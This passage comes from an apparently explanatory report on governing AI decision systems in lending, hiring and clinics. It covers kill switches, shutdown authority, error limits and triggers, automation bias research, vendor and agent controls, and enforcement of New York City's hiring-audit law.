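If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the system that sent out its orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the market-access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

A credit model causes damage more slowly, but a lender can easily make the same mistakes. The lender may have warnings that nobody reads, a limit that isn't connected to the system, and engineers who would rather repair a model than stop it.

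### What trading rules require

The market-access rule dates from 2010 and covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange. A broker must check every electronic order automatically before it reaches the market. It must block any order that would take the broker or a customer past a pre-set financial threshold, or that looks mistaken or duplicated. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker chooses its own thresholds but should be ready to justify them. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

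*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) also requires, with limited exceptions, that the controls be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may use another company's software, but only the broker may adjust the financial thresholds during the day.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires an emergency stop, which it calls "kill functionality". A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. It must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel only the faulty ones. Compliance staff must at all times have direct access to the stop or be able to reach someone who does. Once a year the firm must test that its controls, including the stop, still work with twice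 the heaviest message traffic of the past six months.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities markets authority, explains that a firm can combine switches and procedures instead of having one button for all its systems, provided that a single decision is enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires the exchange to be able to cancel a firm's orders at the firm's request if the firm is technically unable to do so.

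A lender should also record which version of its model decided each application. Cancelling an order stops it before it has any effect, but a lender will already have refused some applicants by the time it halts its model. The record would let staff find those refusals and reconsider them.

### What shutdown authority consists of

Someone must have the authority to shut the system down whenever it is running. A lender could give this authority to its head of risk monitoring, with a named deputy for absences and a duty manager for nights and weekends. A committee is too slow, because a fault that begins on Friday evening would continue until the members could meet.

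The person with authority to shut the system down must be able to act alone. If the head of risk monitoring needs the agreement of the head of personal loans, the head of personal loans can block the shutdown. The person with shutdown authority can ask colleagues for advice but should not have to wait for it.

The holder also needs a switch that works without help from the team that built the model. It should leave the system in a safe state, which for a credit model means new applications go to staff. Some lending software may treat a missing score as a refusal, so switching off the model would refuse every applicant. A practice halt once or twice a year would reveal this.

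Some halts will turn out to be unnecessary, so the holder needs protection from reprisal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the careers of staff who override a system should not suffer if they miss caseload targets. The same protection should apply to the holder who halts one. The organisation should judge a halt on the evidence available at the time, and the holder's bonus should not depend on the number of loans approved.

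In return, the holder must report every halt and the reason for it, perhaps to the chief risk officer within an hour and to the board at its next meeting. The holder should also have to report any red trigger that did not lead to a halt.

The person who shuts the system down should not be the one who decides when to restart it. EU trading rules already require a person designated by senior managers to authorise any substantial update to an algorithm, and a repaired model should be handled with at least as much care. Whoever approves the restart should know what caused the fault, see test results for the repair, and have a plan for the people the faulty model turned away. Separating the two decisions also makes it easier to halt the system, because the person halting it needs only enough evidence to justify stopping and can leave the proof that the model is safe to whoever restarts it.

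### Who should hold it?

| Holder | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner, such as the head of personal loans | Knows the system and its customers well | Loses income or misses targets during a halt |
| Independent risk staff | Earn nothing from keeping the system running | May know less about daily use and may not work at night |
| Front-line clinicians | See harm to a patient first | See too few cases to notice a small rise in errors |
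| Automatic rule | Acts at once and fears nobody | Responds only to what it measures, and sometimes halts a good system |

The business owner should be able to halt a system but never to stop others from halting it. EU trading rules apply the same principle by requiring that risk and compliance staff have enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms.

A doctor who thinks a tool is wrong about a patient should be free to ignore it for that patient without permission. But if every doctor could switch it off for the whole hospital, one bad experience might deprive thousands of patients of a useful tool. It would be better to let any clinician call the person on duty, who must decide within a fixed time whether to switch it off. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020 after nurses complained.

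An automatic shutdown rule is best where harm builds up quickly, the measurement is reliable and the fallback is ready. It would suit a lender that sees a surge in blank income fields. It would be dangerous in an intensive care unit if it switched off a warning system at night with nobody there to take over. There, the rule should call the duty doctor and halt the system only when staff confirm they have taken over.

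Most organisations should therefore combine them. An automatic rule can shut the system down for the clearest faults, independent risk staff can hold the general authority to do so, and front-line staff can stop using the system for the case in front of them.

### What AI law and bank examiners ask for

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse their output. Those people must also be able to interrupt a system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act lets the organisation choose who operates the stop.

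The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

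"Reason to think" is a low threshold. A hospital that finds twice as many missed cancers as usual in a sample of scans could not safely wait three months for conclusive figures. The Act treats a bank as meeting its duty to monitor a system if it follows the governance rules in EU financial law. This provision mentions only monitoring, so a bank should assume that it must still suspend a dangerous system.

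The postponement the Commission proposed in 2025 is now law. These duties will apply to credit and hiring tools from December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

American bank examiners ask similar questions, though no specific rule covers them. Tolomia reports that they ask whether a bank has a kill switch, which people or roles may step in when a system fails, and what the backup plan is. They also ask how the bank would leave a vendor whose system had been compromised. So far the agencies are mainly gathering facts and have not required particular practices. Many banks may have trouble answering, since 72% of bankers in a survey quoted by the software vendor CIMCON named kill switches or the reporting of AI failures as their least-prepared area.

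The OCC's November framework for examiners distinguishes a person who approves each output before use from one who monitors the system with the "authority and practical ability to intervene", according to Morrison Foerster. For systems with serious consequences, the framework suggests that a bank document and test how it would suspend the system, continue the service and recover. None of this is binding, but a bank that has never tested shutting a system down would struggle to show any practical ability to intervene.

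### When does stopping do more harm than continuing?

Halting a system can also do harm, because people wait longer for decisions. The American lender has 100,000 applicants a year, or about 400 each working day. If its underwriters can decide only 150 applications a day by hand, 1,000 people will be waiting after four days, which is almost seven days' work. In a hospital, patients may get sicker while they wait.

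The general rule is to halt the system when continuing is expected to do more harm than the fallback would, including the fallback's harm from delay. Suppose the lender has trained enough extra staff to keep up with applications, and a data fault triples the model's wrongful refusals. As before, each wrongful refusal costs $1,500, including the applicant's loss, and each bad loan costs $6,000.

| | Wrongful refusals a day | Bad loans a day | Overtime and delay | Total cost a day |
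|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model working normally | 29 | 16 | None | $139,500 |
| Model with the fault | 90 | 16 | None | $231,000 |
| Staff decide everything | 45 | 18 | $35,000 | $210,500 |

The lender should halt the model, because staff do less harm than the faulty model even though they make more mistakes than a working one. But if the fault had raised wrongful refusals only to 50 a day, continuing would cost $171,000 and a full halt would cost more. The two options break even at about 76 wrongful refusals a day. The board should find out how well its fallback performs before it sets a red trigger, and may be able to set a stricter one after improving the fallback.

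The rule also helps when nobody yet knows whether the model has a fault. Halting a working model costs the lender an extra $71,000 a day. If staff see a one-in-four chance of a fault that would add $300,000 a day in harm, the expected extra harm is $75,000 a day, which just justifies a halt while they investigate.

In medicine, a poor system can be better than the care that would replace it. Suppose a faulty update cuts the sensitivity of an eye-screening tool from 87% to 70%. Among 100 patients with the disease, it still finds 70. The clinic could halt the tool and refer everyone to a specialist who would find 95% of cases, but if only 40% of patients go, the specialist finds 38. The comparison should also count the harm of false reassurance, because the 30 patients the tool wrongly clears may skip their next check. The clinic could reduce that harm by calling back the patients the faulty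 tool cleared once it has been repaired.

The fallback may also be less accurate than people expect. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could use a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. On those figures, withdrawing a model that only advises doctors would reduce accuracy only slightly, but having doctors take over from a model that decides alone could reduce it a lot. Written cases are much tidier than real patients, so a hospital should measure the difference itself.

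Staff who rarely make the decisions will also get worse at them. A lender could send 5% of applications to staff year-round. This would keep them in practice and give the board a current estimate of the fallback's error rate.

### Stopping part of a system

An organisation can often stop just the failing part of a system and keep the rest running. The lender with 90 wrongful refusals a day could let the model keep approving applicants but have underwriters decide the applications it would refuse. The faulty model refuses about 114 people a day, 90 of whom would repay, and the underwriters can handle that number without extra help. If they approve 60 of the 90 good payers and mistakenly approve four of the 24 who would not repay, there will be 30 wrongful refusals and 20 bad loans. Including $10,000 for staff time and delay, the total cost is $175,000 a day, well below that of a full halt.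 This works only if the fault does not affect approvals.

A halt can also cover only one group of cases. A hospital might stop using a tool for children or for images from one make of scanner, and a lender might stop using its model for applicants from one website. To know which cases to divert, the organisation has to record details such as the patient's age, the make of scanner or the source website for each one.

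The mildest option is to let the system advise while people decide. This is useful when a model is mostly right and staff can check its answers easily, but it is a poor response to a serious fault because people may follow the faulty advice. Hiding the model's answers until staff have recorded their own is safer, and it still lets the organisation collect evidence on whether a repair has worked.

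### Do human overseers notice errors?

People tend to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

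Other medical studies support this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, who were less accurate when given wrong AI advice than when given none. It adds that explaining the AI's reasoning does not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers. Training seems to help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of automation bias were 91% lower among those with more training, but the sample is too small to rely much on that figure.

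The size of the effect varies widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. One group switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An employer that makes recruiters write a paragraph to override a score, but lets them accept it with one click, should therefore expect few overrides.

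Some of this research probably exaggerates automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Where experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the studies found much weaker evidence of bias or none. But real jobs can also involve time pressure, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, notes that findings conflict on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

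Better AI can also make overseers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones.

Most of these experiments test whether people accept wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* points out that people can also fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. Such omissions are the more serious danger for screening tools, since a missed case produces no alert to question.

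Financial officials have begun to doubt that human review is enough. In May, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). *After Human-in-the-Loop* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026) reports that firms at Bank of England discussions said AI agents challenge the idea of a person reviewing each decision, and that they wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

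These doubts apply much more to reviewing individual decisions than to shutting the system down. Nobody at Knight could have checked 1,500 trades a second, but one person could have disconnected the system. Someone who watches error rates and triggers does not have to spot a subtle mistake in a single scan. An executive who is accountable for a system also needs someone who can stop it immediately.

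An organisation that relies on human review should measure how well it works. A hospital could slip 20 cases with known wrong answers into the reviewers' work each month and count how many they correct. If they correct only eight, the board should not assume that review catches most errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known errors in overseers' training.

### Vendors and agents

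Many organisations rent their AI systems, and the vendor may update a model overnight or withdraw the previous version. The customer can usually stop using the output, but may be unable to return to the version that worked. Trading regulators still hold the customer responsible. Under EU rules, a trading firm remains fully responsible when it buys software from a vendor. *Market Access*, from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, criticises firms that relied on vendors' controls without understanding them. Some were unsure what their own thresholds were.

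Before signing a contract, a lender or hospital should secure the right to disconnect the system at once without a penalty, notice before each update, and access to the previous version for long enough to test the new one. If the vendor cannot keep old versions available, the customer needs either a second supplier or enough staff to take over. A fault in a widely used product could send hundreds of hospitals looking for temporary radiologists in the same week, so a fallback that depends on hiring them may fail.

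Agents are harder to stop because they act in several systems at once. Suppose a lending agent requests bank records, updates the customer's file, sends a refusal letter and passes the result to a second agent that sets credit card limits. Switching off the first agent does not recall the letter, correct the file or stop the second agent from using the result. The American Banker article on the 2026 model guidance warns that errors spread this way and that the guidance does not assign responsibility for the consequences. The article cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours.

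Halting an agent therefore requires withdrawing its access to every system it can use, cancelling its queued actions, and stopping or warning any agent that relies on its work. Staff also need a log of completed actions so they can reverse those that are reversible. All this is easier when the agent has fewer permissions. Briefly delaying irreversible actions, such as large payments, gives the person with shutdown authority time to stop them.

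A lender cannot switch off an AI agent that belongs to a customer. Such an agent might submit hundreds of loan applications with slightly different incomes to find out what the lender's model will accept. The lender can block the agent from the application system and send the customer to a member of staff. Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC's framework, a bank's resilience plans may cover outside agents.

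## What does a complete statement look like?

A complete statement puts the limits, the triggers and the shutdown authority into one document that the board approves. Few organisations seem to have one that covers AI. *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026), a report by the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute, includes a 2025 survey of 27 directors, executives and other decision-makers in Australian finance. Although 93% said their organisations used AI, fewer than one in four had included it in their risk appetite statement. The sample is small, but it leans towards larger firms, which are probably ahead of smaller ones.

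### Templates

ISACA's chatbot example has two parts. In the appetite statement, the travel company accepts "a moderate level of risk" from new technology. The tolerance statement limits errors to below 1% and downtime to 0.5% of operating hours. If the company exceeds either limit, it will "promptly enact corrective measures", but the example doesn't name anyone to take them, set a deadline or mention switching the chatbot off. A later step in the same example aims for fewer than 0.5% incorrect responses. At an error rate of 0.7%, a manager could report a success or a breach, depending on which figure they quoted.

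The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is for public bodies, describes five levels of appetite, from "averse" to "eager", for each of nine kinds of risk. It advises departments to adapt the wording and have their board sign it off. A department that is "cautious" about fairness will accept a project with little chance of significantly affecting people's rights or discriminating unfairly, if the benefits outweigh the risk, but the toolkit doesn't define "little chance". An "eager" department will accept a high risk of unfair discrimination in return for exceptional benefits. A board that signed off the "eager" wording would come close to recording that it is willing to break the Equality Act.

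The toolkit scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both on a scale of 1 to 5. This suits a single event, such as a data leak, better than an error rate. A lender with 100,000 applicants is certain to refuse some good ones, so the risk would score 5 for likelihood whether the lender wrongly refused 8% or 18% of good applicants. The impact score might not separate the two cases either, because it relies on measures such as complaints, and applicants who are wrongly refused seldom complain.

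The toolkit's list of remedies is more useful. It includes acceptable performance limits, alerts when live results differ from test results, a procedure for deactivating the system, and a backup. Departments have to supply the numbers, the period and the evidence themselves.

Singapore's industry handbook is mainly a guide to process. MAS published the detailed version in March 2026 with a supplement of case studies (Rahmat Lim, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*, 2026). The shorter version for executives covers 17 subjects. According to Linklaters, these include suitable metrics for each use of AI, and monitoring and contingency plans that a firm writes before release. The detailed version also has a form, the AI Card, on which a vendor describes its model's intended use, technical limitations and training data (reproduced by Fintech News Singapore).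 A lender could attach the completed card to its statement so directors can see whether the vendor designed the model for the decisions it now makes.

### Statements from real organisations

Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, classes AI as a material risk, and its board sets an appetite for it every year. However, its *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) gives neither the appetite nor any limits. It states that safety measures "may include" a way to shut a model down or switch to a fallback, but doesn't give the number of models that have one. The bank may have good reasons for keeping its limits private, since fraudsters could exploit a published trigger and opposing lawyers could quote a limit.

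WWL, a National Health Service trust in and around Wigan in northern England, publishes its risk appetite statement. In *Risk Appetite Statements 2026/27* (2026), the board is "cautious" about threats to patient safety, tolerating a risk score of up to 10, and "open" to opportunities to improve safety, tolerating a score of up to 12. The statement does not mention AI. An AI screening tool for cancer would be both an opportunity and a threat, because it finds some cancers sooner and misses others. If it scored 12, it would be within the limit for opportunities but above the limit for threats. The statement contains no error rates or instructions for what to do when a score is too high.

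The clearest limit comes from a much smaller body, South Australia's energy and water ombudsman (EWOSA), whose *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* rules out using AI to make final decisions about complaints. Checking compliance with such a ban requires no sample or confidence interval. A lender whose model is meant to make final decisions can't adopt this ban, but it can ban other uses just as plainly.

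### A statement for the lender

The American lender with 100,000 applicants a year could adopt the statement below. All the figures in it are illustrative, and another lender should work out its own.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We use the model to decide personal loan applications because it makes fewer wrongful refusals and fewer bad loans than our underwriters. |
| Prohibited uses | Nobody may use the model for another product, run a version that the risk staff have not approved, or set a different cut-off for any race or sex. |
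| Wrongful refusals | Over any four quarters, we refuse no more than 10% of applicants who would have repaid, and no more than 2% without offering a review by a member of staff. |
| Bad loans | No more than 5.5% of the loans we approve in any four quarters default within a year. |
| Disparity | If any group's approval rate for a quarter is below 90% of the highest and the gap is statistically significant (*z* above 2), we find the cause within 30 days, test less harmful alternatives and record our decision. |
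| Amber triggers | The model refuses 18% of a day's applicants, wrongful refusals reach 9%, or bad loans reach 5%. The risk staff start an investigation within one working day. |
| Red triggers | The model refuses 25% of a day's applicants: full halt. We exceed either error limit: halt for the decisions affected. |
| Shutdown authority | The head of risk monitoring, a named deputy and a duty manager can each halt all or part of the model alone, without waiting for a trigger. Only the chief risk officer can approve a restart. |
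| Fallback | Underwriters and trained reserve staff decide up to 400 applications a day, and no applicant waits more than three working days. After a repair, we reconsider everyone the faulty model refused. |
| Review | Twelve months after approval, or sooner after a halt, a new model or a change in the law. |

With its cut-off at 20%, the lender expects to refuse 8% of good applicants. If it set the limit at 8%, chance alone would put it in breach about half the time, so the limit is 10%. The lender needs limits on both types of error because a manager could reduce bad loans by moving the cut-off back to 9%, but the lender would then wrongly refuse almost 18% of good applicants, which is above the 10% limit.

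To measure wrongful refusals, the lender approves 400 of its 13,200 refused applicants at random each year. If 218 of them repay, it can estimate that it wrongly refuses 8% of good applicants, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7.3% to 8.7%. The other 182 would default, costing the lender about $1 million a year. The lender applies its limit to the estimate rather than the top of the interval because a refused applicant can ask for a review or try another lender.

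Those results arrive a year late, so the daily triggers use the share of applicants refused. On a normal day the model refuses about 53 of 400 applicants, 29 of them wrongly. A full halt breaks even at about 76 wrongful refusals a day. If a fault raised wrongful refusals to that level and changed nothing else, the model would refuse 100 people, so the red trigger is 25%. The amber trigger is 18%, or 72 refusals, which chance alone would produce about once a year.

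### What changes for hiring and for the clinic

| Line | Hiring screen | Clinic's eye-screening tool | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error limits | Scores correlate with later performance reviews at 0.2 or above, with 95% confidence | Misses no more than 10% of patients with the disease and flags no more than 15% of those without it | The number of vacancies causes most wrongful refusals in hiring. A missed case can cost a patient their sight. |
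| Evidence | Reviews after a year, for people hired while recruiters could not see the scores | 200 cases a month that specialists have confirmed | Employers never see how rejected applicants would have done. Specialists can examine patients the tool passed as clear. |
| Disparity | Selection rate below 90% of the highest at any stage, with *z* above 2 | A gap of more than two percentage points in the share of cases missed | A fair final result does not excuse an unfair test. Flagged patients get care, so missed cases matter most. |
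| Red trigger | Recruiters find more than five misread applications in a random 100 | 33 misses in a month, or one result filed under the wrong name | Job performance takes too long to measure. One misfiled result proves a fault. |
| Fallback | Recruiters read the applications and the vacancy waits | Specialists examine patients, and staff recall those the faulty tool cleared | A vacancy can usually wait a few weeks, but an untreated eye may not. |

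These figures are also illustrative. All three statements have the same ban on unapproved versions, the same right to halt the system without anyone else's approval, and the same requirement for separate approval to restart it.

The clinic needs a longer period to check its disparity limit than its error limit. A gap of two percentage points, such as 9% of cases missed in men and 11% in women, becomes statistically significant only with about 1,800 confirmed cases of each sex. At 100 cases of each sex a month, that takes 18 months. The clinic should either write that period into the statement or pool its results with other clinics.

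### Which lines belong to the board?

In *IMHO*, an opinion article for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, Kolich (2025) describes board members who want to control AI but are wary of stepping into operational management. Kolich suggests they update their existing risk appetite statement and follow progress through regular reports to a committee.

The board should approve any line that, if changed, would alter how much harm the lender accepts or who bears it. That covers the purpose, the prohibited uses, the two error limits, the disparity limit, the red triggers and the longest wait under the fallback. The board should also decide which posts hold shutdown authority, because managers could otherwise give it to someone who loses a bonus when the model stops. The chief risk officer can set the amber triggers and choose the named deputies. The head of personal loans can adjust the cut-off,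 as long as the results stay within both error limits.

The board should also approve the method of measurement. Suppose a lender measures wrongful refusals by approving some refused applicants at random and seeing whether they repay. If an analyst starts estimating the rate from existing borrowers instead, it might fall from 11% to 7% even though the system makes the same decisions. The board doesn't need to check the formula, but nobody should be able to replace the evidence behind a limit without the board's consent.

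The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute recommend that whoever deploys an AI system not be the only judge of its risk. A commercial template from Tech Jack Solutions has the risk team monitor the thresholds but makes system owners responsible for reporting breaches upwards. The owner has the most to lose from such a report, so the risk team should also report breaches.

### Exceptions that expire

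An exception is permission to exceed a limit in stated cases until a stated date. Suppose a flood closes the main employer in a town where the American lender has 4% of its loans, and 30% of those borrowers default. The overall default rate rises from 4.6% to 5.6%, which breaches the limit although nothing is wrong with the model. The board's risk committee could allow 6% for a year, provided defaults on all other loans stay below 5%. Without that condition, the higher limit could hide a real deterioration elsewhere.

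The person who asks for an exception should not be the one who grants it. The chief risk officer can grant exceptions to the limits that the board has delegated, and the board or its risk committee can grant exceptions to the rest. Nobody should be able to grant an exception to a ban on a particular use or to an order to halt. Each exception should expire automatically, so that the lender returns to the ordinary limit even if nobody remembers to end the exception. Each report to the board should list the exceptions in force. If the lender wants to renew an exception a second time, the board should consider whether the limit itself is wrong.

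Published policies seldom give details about exceptions. Commonwealth Bank requires its AI systems to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI, with rare exceptions in areas such as fraud. The type of case is identified and the reason is obvious, but the bank's report doesn't specify who approves an exception or when it ends.

Some exceptions are predictable enough to plan for. Vendors, for example, often refuse to disclose a model's training data. According to Fintech News Singapore, the Singapore handbook advises firms to decide beforehand what they will accept instead, such as their own tests, confirmation from an outside auditor, or the vendor's promise to cover certain legal costs. For a model that makes consequential decisions, the lender should insist on tests or an audit, because the vendor's promise would compensate the lender but not help applicants.

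### Changing a limit without fitting it to the results

A limit needs to change when a recession, a better model or new evidence about harm makes it wrong. The danger is that a board loosens a limit because the lender has breached it, and finds reasons afterwards.

Suppose wrongful refusals reach 11%, and the head of personal loans produces research showing that a refused applicant loses only $300, not $900. That would move the best cut-off from 20% to 13% and justify a higher limit. The research may be right, but nobody would have looked for it if the rate had been 8%, and nobody has looked equally hard for contrary research. Before changing the figure, the board should ask someone with no stake in the result to review all the evidence on applicants' losses.

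A recession is easier to handle. The board can repeat its original calculation with the new default rate and keep the same values for each kind of harm. The limit for bad loans may rise as a result, but the board's standards have not changed.

Some rules make it harder to change a limit to suit the results. The statement can list in advance the findings that would justify changing a limit. A new limit should apply only to later decisions, so that any earlier breach stays on the record and somebody still has to explain it. For four quarters after a change, the lender can report results against both the old and new limits. Managers should be free to tighten a delegated trigger but should have to tell the board when they loosen one.

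Small changes to a limit also add up. If the board raised the limit on wrongful refusals by one percentage point a year, "in line with experience", it would rise from 10% to 15% in five years. The lender could then refuse 4,500 more good applicants a year. Printing the original limit beside the current one in every report would show how far it has moved.

The board should also be ready to tighten a limit when results improve. If a new model wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants and the limit stays at 10%, its error rate could double before the lender was in breach.

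## Do written limits change what organisations do?

A lender could adopt that whole statement and still keep using a failing model. Few people have studied limits on AI systems directly. The better evidence comes from banks, hospitals and public bodies that set limits on other things, or failed to.

### How many organisations could halt a model?

The most quoted figure is misleading. In June, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covered a survey of 230 American banking professionals that the information company Wolters Kluwer ran in April. The headline doesn't match the survey question, which was "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" (Wolters Kluwer, *AI Risk and Governance Index*, 2026). Of the four possible answers, about 38% of respondents chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34% chose kill-switch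 protocols, which add up to the headline's 72%. The others chose compensating customers or resisting attacks.

A bank with a good kill switch and even better plans for everything else would count towards the 72%. If everyone had answered at random, about half would have picked one of those two areas. The respondents were individuals, some of whom may work for the same bank. Wolters Kluwer (2026) made a similar mistake when its press release described the 34% as people whose protocols "aren't in place". The company sells compliance products to banks, so it benefits if banks feel unprepared.

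In a later survey, FT Longitude, the Financial Times' research arm, questioned 300 banking executives in 31 countries for SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 42% lacked a defined kill switch for models that cross preset boundaries, 26% had no policy on AI model risk, and only 19% monitored drift in real time. Almost all used AI in decisions, but only 18% had AI governance in operation, according to *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026).

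Based on those figures, more than half of banks may have a kill switch, though an executive's answer can't show that the switch works. Grant Thornton (2026) surveyed 950 business executives and found that banks were more likely than any other industry surveyed to call their AI controls untested. Deloitte, which like Grant Thornton sells advice on AI governance, puts only 13% of banks in its top governance category.

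Surveys by organisations with less to sell also show gaps. The National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, reported in 2025 that more than 60% of boards set aside time to discuss AI, but only about 27% had written AI into a committee's duties. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from about 2,400 American hospitals to a 2023 survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. The federal health IT office later reported higher figures for 2024, with 82% testing for accuracy and 74% for bias. A hospital could run both tests without having decided what result would make it reject a model.

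Actual limits are therefore probably rarer than policies, committees and tests. APRA's review of large Australian firms points the same way.

### Do banks with stronger risk staff lose less?

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) studied more than 70 of the largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. It used an index to measure the power of each bank's risk staff. The index was higher if, for example, the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives or earned nearly as much as the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee met often and had members with banking experience.

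They then compared the index with several outcomes, including tail risk. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

It is hard to tell whether the risk staff caused this. A cautious chief executive may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid subprime mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well with a weaker risk officer too. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time. This removes the effect of fixed differences between banks, but not the effect of a new chief executive who changes both the bank's lending and the risk officer's pay. A randomised experiment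 would settle the question, but regulators are unlikely to assign strong and weak risk officers to banks at random.

Other research supports this result. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. Good governance in the ordinary sense did not have the same effect. Beltratti and Stulz (2012) found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse, perhaps because shareholders had wanted them to take the risks that later went wrong.

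These studies have two gaps for a board setting limits on AI. The first is that Ellul and Yerramilli measured the standing of the people who enforce limits, but not whether the bank had written any limits. The second is that the outcomes were the bank's own losses, so a powerful risk officer could reduce bad loans by refusing more good applicants, and the bank would look safer on all these measures.

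### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of their hiring tools. The audits have no pass mark, so the rule tests whether disclosure alone changes behaviour. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with poor results, and that employers would choose fairer tools to avoid embarrassment.

Five months after New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.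 Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test, and the law can require only one of two employers using the same model to publish anything. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the resulting ambiguity, in which a missing audit may mean that an employer is hiding one or that it has no tool the law covers.

Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.80. Most tools may be fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish. The highest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. If an employer thinks it has a one in 50 chance of paying the full amount, its expected fine for not publishing is about $11,000 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.75 could lead to a discrimination claim that costs far more.

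The chance of a fine may have been even lower. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

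Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the city received very few complaints and did not check why. Applicants cannot complain about a tool if they never learn that it scored them.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The agency also has a larger budget and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal enforcement official, but in November its most prominent work still concerned prices, subscriptions and similar consumer matters. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the city investigates. In August Cunningham and Witt were still warning employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk.

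The law has shown that a duty to publish is weak when the organisation decides whether the duty applies and loses more by publishing than by keeping quiet. It has not shown that disclosure fails when enforced, because hardly anyone enforced the law. A company's own limit has the same weakness if the head of personal loans decides which models count as "decision models", so the risk staff should keep the list of those models.

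From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about AI hiring tools but not to audit the tools, although courts may take bias testing into account.

### Five years of warnings about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation, not machine learning, to decide that people on welfare owed the government money. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes reported on it in July 2023.

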